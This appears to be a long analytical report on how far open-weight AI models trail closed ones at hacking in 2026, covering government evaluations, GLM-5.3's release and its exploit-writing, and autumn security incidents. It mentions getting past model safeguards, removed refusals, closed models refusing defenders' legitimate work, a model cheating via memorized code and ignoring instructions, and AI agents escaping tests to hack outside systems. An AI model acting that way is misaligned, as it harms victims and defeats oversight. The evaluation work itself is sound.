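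Testers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by the capability gap, the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that equals it. They give both kinds of model the same tasks, match each open-weight model to the closed model with the closest score, and compare release dates. The best public tests cover hacking, and the gap could be larger or smaller for fraud, propaganda or biology.

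### AISI's measurement in July 2026

AISI got its figure of 4 to 7 months by testing two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways. It first gave them 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would normally need to solve them. Eighteen are for technical people with little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for people with three to ten years, and eight for people with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

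GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its overall result was level with that of Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking.

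AISI treats this larger gap as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long job on track. A better harness might fix the second problem, so a determined attacker could get further than AISI did. AISI didn't tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

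The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If CrowdStrike is right that money limits many attackers, a weaker model like DeepSeek V4-Pro could sometimes be the better choice, because it allows about 70 attempts on the network for the price of one with Opus.

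The simulated network has no defenders or alarms, so every model looks more dangerous than it would be against a well-protected company. This distorts the comparison between models less, unless some are much easier to detect than others.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) 181 times. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

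Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. At the time of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found had not yet been fixed.

A company benefits when people think its product is too powerful to sell, so outside tests of Mythos Preview matter. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier frontier models. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That result mostly concerns writing exploits. The evidence is less clear for finding flaws,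 which earlier models already did well. Glasswing's partners found far more flaws than before, but they also spent far more on looking. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Mythos Preview also shows a weakness in measuring the gap in months. When AISI published its study in July, GLM-5.2 was four months behind in the sense that it matched models from February. But Mythos Preview, a much better model, had come out in between. CAISI compared the two on ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 fixed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Software then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker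 likes. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the possible total and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in June would therefore have had a far stronger model than any freely available one, even though the measured gap was only a few months. AISI cautioned that its July figure was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump.

Unlike in its biology test, CAISI ran the closed models here without their outer filters, though it left their trained refusals in place.

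### Kimi K3, still well behind in July

The next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not repeat the jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench and never got as far as running its own code. The strongest models got that far on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, completing the whole attack in one of ten runs. Digital Today reports that Mythos Preview completed it in three runs in April, and *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it in six in May.

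| Model | Weights | Released | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Strongest US models tested by July 2026 | Closed | Various | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

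Kimi K3 completed as many steps on average as a closed model about five months older. Its single success matters more to a criminal trying many small, badly protected companies than to someone who wants to get into one alert target. The first can tolerate nine failures in ten, while the second may be caught after one failure.

### GLM-5.3 and the jump in exploit writing

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. Z.ai had trained the model to do this by having it practise on security tasks.

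Z.ai's most striking claim was a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). This is weak evidence that the two models are equal, because Z.ai tested its own model and Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models are too close to the highest achievable score for the test to distinguish them.

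Anthropic's own comparison is more informative because it counts complete exploits. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be chance. On a second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Both models failed far more often than they succeeded, but an attacker can discard the failed attempts and use the exploits that work.

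Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if governments and customers come to see open ones as dangerous. It had less reason to want this result, in which a free model nearly equalled the one it had held back five months earlier. Its commercial interest is more of a concern for its safeguard test, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models.

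Government testers also found a large improvement. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI judged on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested it on ExploitBench in October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 reached the top tier, running its own code, for seven of the 41 flaws and redirected the program for an eighth. Opus 4.8 reached the top tier for one flaw and GLM-5.2 for none.

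| Model | Weights | CAISI's ExploitBench score | Japanese institute's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% (with AISI) | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | About 61%, best of three attempts | 52.1%, one attempt |

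Taking the best of three attempts raises a score, so the 61% is not enough to conclude that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figure of 54.4% is between the two government results, so the company wasn't exaggerating, at least on this test.

The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion because GLM-5.3 scored under 4% in its first trial, well below the model's predecessor. The testers found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three harness settings that controlled how the harness used the model's reasoning and passed earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 52.1%. They don't know which of the three made the difference. A low score may therefore mean only that the tester set the model up badly, and attackers can keep trying other setups.

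GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, arrived between four and five months after it, sooner than Anthropic had expected. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) predicted that models of that level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came out about three months after that prediction.

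But Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not do this with Mythos Preview, and that its hacking ability came from general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. A model trained for one skill can match a stronger model at that skill and still be well behind it at everything else an attack requires.

### Attacks with many stages

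A test by Irregular, an AI security company, gives some sign of this. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused nothing and completed three of the thirteen at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

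Closed models have done better. On the same benchmark, Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Those figures are the average share of runs that succeeded, whereas Irregular's result for GLM-5.3 counts any scenario that it completed even once. The two can still be compared in one direction. A model that ever completes only three scenarios out of thirteen cannot average more than

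$$\frac{3}{13} \approx 23\%$$

even if it never fails at those three. So unless Irregular has changed the scenarios, GLM-5.3 is behind Mythos Preview on long attacks, despite being about level with it on single exploits. It might be ahead of Opus 4.8 or behind it.

Irregular compares the result to a progression it had seen in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That would put GLM-5.3 up to eight months behind. AISI had also found a larger gap on long attacks than on short tasks, so one tester's setup is less likely to explain the pattern.

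Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it had memorized in training. Such memorization would help an attacker against well-known open-source software but not against a company's private code. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem affects what the scores mean more than how the models rank. ExploitBench has a similar weakness because the flaws it tests are public and may have appeared in a model's training data.

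### From a flaw to a stolen file

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that carried an attack through to theft, though only from the researchers' own machines. Mozilla publishes fixes to the code of its Firefox browser some time before users receive them. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and asked it to attack the version people were still using.

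The model first had to work out what the flaw was from its fix. In one attempt it then found a way to read and change the browser's memory, but other protections still kept it from the user's files. To get past them, it had to add several more stages, diagnosing crashes and dropping approaches that didn't work. For the most recent versions it also needed a second, unpublished flaw. It ended up with a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

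GLM-5.3 managed this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each version took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing. But Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early experiments and a realistic offline copy of the environment. No provider's safeguards interfered. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, but say that nothing else distinguished them from real attackers.

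A page with a working exploit harms nobody until people visit it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* lists finding targets, getting the exploit to them and avoiding detection as further work that takes time and money, but says that writing the exploit used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise. The remaining work is only partly reassuring, because fraudsters have practised getting people to open links for decades, and a model that writes the exploit leaves them with more familiar tasks.

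Epoch AI spent about as much attacking Chrome and made no progress. This is compatible with the ExploitBench results because ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without the other protections in a complete browser. GLM-5.3 could therefore take over V8 in several cases and still fail to get out of Chrome. Epoch AI warns that an attack might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

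### The closed models of late 2026

The security company XBOW used a closed OpenAI model available to the public to combine three flaws in Chrome and run code on the underlying Windows computer, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). The work took six days, and Google has since fixed all three flaws.

In October Anthropic described an unnamed model that combined four Chrome flaws to break out of the browser's protections within seconds of a page loading. InternetUA's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android за секунди* (2026) lists four more exploits from the same tests. One gave full control of a Linux server over the network, but only if the server was configured in a particular way. Another copied photos from a locked Android phone connected by cable. Developers have fixed these flaws as well as the Chrome ones, and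 there is no evidence that anybody used the exploits in a real attack.

These comparisons are not matched, because XBOW's researchers worked with their model, while Epoch AI left GLM-5.3 to work alone from published repairs. Both closed-model results also come from companies with products to sell. Still, the comparisons agree with the benchmarks. Anthropic rates Mythos 5, from June, as modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as another very large leap beyond the earlier trend, and Irregular found that Sol could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 trails the leading models.

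GLM-5.3 had therefore nearly caught up with the April frontier in one important skill, but the frontier had since advanced. Comparing it only with Mythos Preview would understate a thief's likely advantage. So would any comparison based on release dates, because a thief inside a laboratory could take a model before its release, and Anthropic had not released the model it tested in October. But Epoch AI expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early figures from its developer suggested that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

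The dates also limit what we can learn from the record of misuse. Until GLM-5.3's weights came out, no criminal had a free model that could write exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview. The forum discussions, the exposed servers and CrowdStrike's four groups nearly all date from before then.

### Tests by experts

Skilled researchers ran all of these tests. They built the networks, wrote the harnesses, and knew what a working exploit looks like. A petty criminal who had set up GLM-5.3 the way the Japanese institute first did would probably have decided it was useless. AISI's easiest level, for technical people without security experience, describes how hard the tasks are, not who was using the model. Anthropic's engineers without security training still had the technical skills of people who work as engineers at an AI company.

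None of the tests measures how much an unskilled person can do with one of these models, and the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied got little out of even a strong closed model. But if somebody publishes a good harness for a model like GLM-5.3, others can use it without understanding how it works. CrowdStrike's two less skilled groups similarly relied on simple harnesses from the internet.

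For capable attackers, the tests may instead understate what open-weight models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of these models, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place. A professional group could remove the refusals, train the model further on the kind of target it attacks, and spend months on one harness, while the testers had limited time before publishing.

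## The release of GLM-5.3 as a natural experiment

In late August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the first model anyone could download that wrote exploits about as well as the one Anthropic had held back in April. People had spent those months arguing about what would happen if criminals got such a model, and the release is the closest test yet of their predictions. Several security emergencies followed in October, but nobody has shown that the two most prominent were connected to GLM-5.3.

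### From announcement to download

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. For the next two weeks it withheld the weights and let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings. It also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article. Axios reports the company's claim that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

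Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have what Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

It is unclear what the two-week delay achieved. Baptista and Chen list the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training comes with the download, and Anthropic's testers got past the model's refusals easily. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, concludes that outsiders can't judge whether the delay helped.

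Sources disagree on when GLM-5.3 was released. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, gives 25 August, and KIberblick gives 28 August. The later date is more likely, because KIberblick wrote its account the next day and the first compressed copies it lists also date from the 28th. The three-day difference does not affect a study that counts attacks by month.

The GLM-5.3 licence lets anyone use, change, share and sell the model, with one unusual condition. Companies that sell access to AI models and have revenue above $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. This might make a few very large cloud companies more careful, but it doesn't restrict anyone else. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has a standard MIT licence without the condition.

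By 2 September the full model had 94,403 downloads and Flash had 441,348, according to noze. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, later showed 410,074 downloads of the full model in a month. Many of these downloads were probably automated or repeated.

Running the model is harder than downloading it. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights and takes up 1,508 gigabytes uncompressed. The smallest compressed copy is 217 gigabytes but performs noticeably worse. A less compressed copy, at 467 gigabytes, just fits on a Mac that costs a little over €10,000. KIberblick therefore argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone who can afford such a machine could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model.

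That is right about the price, but a commercial provider can refuse requests and close accounts. Criminals may not need their own machine either. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) discusses companies that sell access to abliterated models, including a version of DeepSeek. Their customers avoid both the hardware and the refusals, though the companies can see the requests.

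The release was also less abrupt than it seems. Z.ai states that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 in June, so a well-funded group could have tried similar training on it before August.

### What people had warned of

Most of the warnings date from the week in April when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several of them. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that capabilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he expected "chaos", and that attackers with Mythos would have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" covering nearly every program in the world.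 (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's developer doesn't yet know about.) On 10 April Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile state hackers got the model.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August, three days after its announcement, by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a commercial interest in restrictions on free competitors, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

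Wiblin and Mowshowitz described what would happen if attackers got Mythos in April, when nearly all the flaws it had found were still unfixed. Anthropic said that the consequences could be severe, and a quiet autumn can't refute that. In September, Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, made a narrower claim that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors. This can be true even if few of them use those capabilities.

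Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, gave a different warning in the summer. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a private AI agent could help with many tasks at once. A criminal could manage several hacking agents and check on them occasionally. If Saxe is right, the effect began in June with GLM-5.2 and consists of many ordinary attacks, so a study comparing the months before and after August would miss much of it.

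### Lambert's argument

When GLM-5.3 was released, Nathan Lambert, a prominent writer on open-weight models, described it as a step towards an inevitable spread of strong hacking capabilities, according to traeai. A little over a month after the weights came out, he argued that the alarm in April had been misplaced. He said GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, but there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected a clear increase in security incidents, but one that looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

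Lambert also said that the leading advocates of what he called fear mongering had in effect made a falsifiable prediction. By his account, they expected current open-weight models to cause substantial, unprecedented harm by crippling cyber infrastructure. He expected them to be wrong.

This prediction is more specific than the warnings Lambert quotes. None of the three quotations mentions current open-weight models, and Anthropic's gives no date. Critics told him that people at the frontier companies had never said it would be a true disaster. Lambert replied that what matters is how people hear a warning, especially in the federal government. This is a fair complaint about how companies communicate, but how an audience heard a warning doesn't affect whether it was correct.

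The distinction between an acceleration and a step change is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that serious attacks were growing by 3% a month before the release. A step change might raise them by half at once, after which they would keep growing at 3%. An acceleration might raise the growth rate to 6%. Relative to the number of attacks before the release, the two paths after *n* months are

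$$\text{step: } 1.5 \times 1.03^{n} \qquad \text{acceleration: } 1.06^{n}$$

After one month, the step has added far more attacks than the acceleration. After a year the two are nearly level, with attacks at 2.14 times the starting number under the step and 2.01 times under the acceleration, and after about 14 months the acceleration overtakes the step. The growth rates behind these figures are invented. The main difference between the two paths is that an acceleration gives defenders time to respond, and whether it does less harm depends on how well they use that time.

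On 30 October, after several weeks of bad security news, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he is not a security expert. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains its software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to those who had warned in measured terms of a new era of instability. He wrote that the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products, but that this could change.

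The restatement narrows the disagreement. Lambert and the more careful people who gave warnings both expect a damaging period with more attacks. Lambert is betting that engineers will keep up with the repairs and that public infrastructure will keep working.

### The surge in disclosed flaws

Security workers began calling the month "Black October" after a run of critical disclosures, including flaws in PHP and the software development platform GitLab. Lambert describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities and cites a Wall Street Journal report that security emergency responders were under strain.

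A disclosure usually means that a defender has found a flaw and told its developer. More disclosures therefore indicate more searching, which AI has made much easier. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai's count of 2,400 covers its GLM models in general and doesn't separate GLM-5.3's share. The documented contribution of open-weight models to the surge in disclosures therefore came from defenders.

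Some defenders have needed open-weight models because closed ones refused to help. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused. KIberblick describes an open-source developer who could not get a commercial model to analyse a flaw in their own software.

But disclosure can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was and many users take days or weeks to install it. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) gives more detail on Epoch AI's experiment, in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox. Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until users have received them. GLM-5.3 had only the browser's code, a few simple tools and the information public that day, yet it recognised which changes were security fixes and chose its own line of attack. If attackers can do this routinely, a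 rise in fixes also gives them more flaws to exploit. Attacks on real users would be evidence that criminals have done this with GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's experiment included none.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The only people known to have discovered the flaws were therefore defenders using closed models.

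News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would have a working exploit before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation.

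Nobody has shown that the people who attacked the decoys used GLM-5.3. They could have, since the model can turn a published fix into an exploit, as it did with Firefox. They could equally have used a closed model or written the exploit by hand.

PHP2Shell is better evidence about defence. Two critical flaws in software that most of the web depends on became public when anyone could download a strong exploit-writing model, and no wave of break-ins followed in the first five days. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but less strongly because large websites shut out visitors to protect themselves, and because an intruder who got in quietly that week might not be discovered for months.

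### The Binance theft

In late October thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new thing about the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. The published findings don't connect the theft with GLM-5.3. The timing also makes a large role for the model less likely, because its weights had been public for only two months when the money disappeared, and some of the preparation may have come before their release.

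Lambert points out that the cryptocurrency industry has such a long history of thefts that it is a poor place to look for new harms from AI. A free model should also matter least to North Korea's hackers, who were stealing large sums before any model could write an exploit. If investigators later find that the thieves used an open-weight model, they would still need to show that the model made a difference.

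### Looking for crimes with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3

The autumn forensic reports identify Claude and DeepSeek models but do not name GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 in any attack. CrowdStrike's four groups were active between May and August, so they had little chance to use Kimi K3, which came out in July, and almost no chance to use GLM-5.3. The model used in the attack on British schools that Bitdefender described in November is unidentified, so it could have been GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or another model.

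Axios reports another case, in which researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. They found this in the week of Z.ai's announcement, just too early to count, because GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public. "Open-source agent" may also describe only the harness, which could have sent its requests to a closed model.

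Criminals have ordinary reasons to be slow to adopt GLM-5.3. They tend to use older, cheaper models they already know, and a new model is of little use until somebody has a suitable harness for it. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, according to AsiaOne, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants an agent to work unattended. The lack of a named case in the first three months is therefore about what one would expect, even if the model eventually becomes popular with criminals.

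### No untouched comparison group

Z.ai published the weights to the whole world at once, so researchers have no unaffected country or group to use as a comparison.

Researchers could instead compare attacks on different browsers. In Epoch AI's experiment, Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox but made no progress against Chrome. If the release helps attackers, attacks on Firefox users should rise faster than attacks on Chrome users.

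The comparison would fail if something else changed for only one browser, and closed models may have caused such a change. If criminals used a publicly available OpenAI model to break into Chrome, as XBOW did, attacks on Chrome would also rise, and the comparison would understate GLM-5.3's effect. Attackers may also ignore Firefox, however easy it becomes to attack, because it has only about 200 million users.

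Closed models improved throughout the period. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. By October anyone could pay for GPT-6 Astra or one of the Claude 5.5 models, and an attacker who got past their safeguards would have had a stronger tool than GLM-5.3. A general rise in attacks that autumn would therefore be weak evidence that open-weight models were responsible.

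Incident counts from the summer could also include AI security incidents that had no criminal behind them. WIRED reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers revealed cases in which AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside systems. Including those cases in the "before" period would make the later increase look smaller.

GLM-5.3 was also the only free model of its kind for just a short time. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised the weights by 4 November. From then on, researchers can't easily separate the effects of the two models. This makes it harder to judge Z.ai's decision, but not to study what free access to such models does in general, since it doesn't matter then which model a criminal used.

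### The five-month head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April, 143 days before 28 August. The 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners found are the main result of this head start so far. A flaw is repaired only once developers have written and tested a fix and users have installed it.

The head start is the biggest difficulty for Lambert's conclusion about April. He infers from a fairly quiet September that an open Mythos would have been survivable five months earlier. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had fixed some of the flaws that a Mythos-level model can find, and an open Mythos would have arrived before. If *r* is the share of possible attacks that the repairs prevented, then

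$$\text{effect in April} = \frac{\text{effect in August}}{1 - r}$$

Suppose that GLM-5.3 adds 20 serious attacks a month. A release in April would have added 40 a month if the repairs prevented half of the possible attacks, and 200 if they prevented nine in ten. Nobody has measured *r*, so a quiet autumn is consistent with both Lambert's view and the view that Glasswing averted a disaster.

Lambert can reasonably reply that if the weights had been public in April, every defender would have had them, not only Anthropic's partners. He thinks open models help balance attack and defence, and the Hugging Face case is an example. The weakness of this reply is that an attacker can use a new exploit the same day, while a hospital may take weeks to install a fix that already exists.

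The head start may also have helped attackers a little. Each fix that Glasswing's partners make in public code gives a model like GLM-5.3 another hint about how to attack users who update slowly. For those users, *r* could be close to zero or even negative.

### How long the evidence takes to arrive

Attackers need time to adopt a model, and victims and investigators need time to discover an attack, trace it and publish. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that criminal use of GLM-5.3 grows steadily from nothing to *N* serious attacks a month over six months, and that each attack becomes public *d* months after it happens. Then the number of attacks that are public *t* months after the release is

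$$\frac{N\,(t-d)^2}{12} \qquad \text{for } d \le t \le d+6$$

If *N* is 30 and *d* is two months, the public would have known of essentially no attacks when Lambert restated his view on 30 October, two months after the release. By 5 December it would have known of about four. If investigators can identify the model in only one attack in ten, the expected number of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by that date is about 0.4, and the chance of none is about 68%.

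By the end of February 2027, the same assumptions give 40 known attacks, including four in which investigators have identified the model. The chance of having no identified cases by then would be about 2%. These inputs are guesses, but under any similar ones, the lack of identified cases in the first three months is weak evidence and would become much stronger if it lasted six to nine months.

The delay applies to quiet intrusions but much less to the disaster that Lambert says others predicted. If attackers had used GLM-5.3 to shut down payment systems or hospitals across several countries, the outages would have been public within hours, even if identifying the model took months. The absence of such attacks in the autumn therefore already counts against the view that crippling attacks would follow a public release within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about whether theft and extortion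 are rising steadily.

### What each side should expect to see

Lambert wrote that after years of debate about open-weight models "we will start to get some real answers". That would require people on each side to say in advance which observations could prove them wrong. The observations below would distinguish their views reasonably well. The dates are estimates based on the delays above.

| Observation | Which view it would favour | When it could be clear |
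|---|---|---|
| Essential services in several countries fail for days, and investigators trace the attack to an open-weight model | Those who warned of disaster | The failure at once, the model within months |
| Investigators recover GLM-5.3 or a model built from it from many exposed attack servers | Those who warned, if the attacks needed exploits the groups could not write before | February to May 2027 |
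| Attackers exploit flaws within days of a public fix far more often, mainly in software that open-weight models can attack | Those who warned of a large rise in harm | Spring 2027 |
| Attacks rise, but about as fast as before August | Lambert | Summer 2027, with a full year of data |
| Groups that leave their servers exposed still mostly use closed models | Lambert, and anyone who thinks refusals hinder attackers little | February to May 2027 |

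A moderate rise in attacks would be the hardest result to interpret. Lambert and nearly everyone who disagreed with him predicted a clear increase, so a moderate rise would favour neither side unless they had agreed on its size beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI could help by publishing how many attackers stop using their services after each open release. If criminals are moving to models that nobody can monitor, some of them should disappear from the providers' logs, and the providers could see this well before investigators caught the same criminals elsewhere.

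## What happened when model weights and hacking tools leaked

Z.ai took two weeks to prepare for publishing GLM-5.3, but a developer whose weights leak may get no time to prepare. Two language models leaked in 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have publicly traced a crime to either. By contrast, criminals were using American hacking tools within weeks of their leak in 2017, and two attacks that followed did enormous damage.

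### LLaMA, March 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta said it would decide case by case, CyberScoop reported. About a week after applications opened, someone posted a link to the entire package on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with others, so there was no central copy for Meta to take down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page. Meta asked Hugging Face and GitHub to remove copies, but the weights continued to spread.

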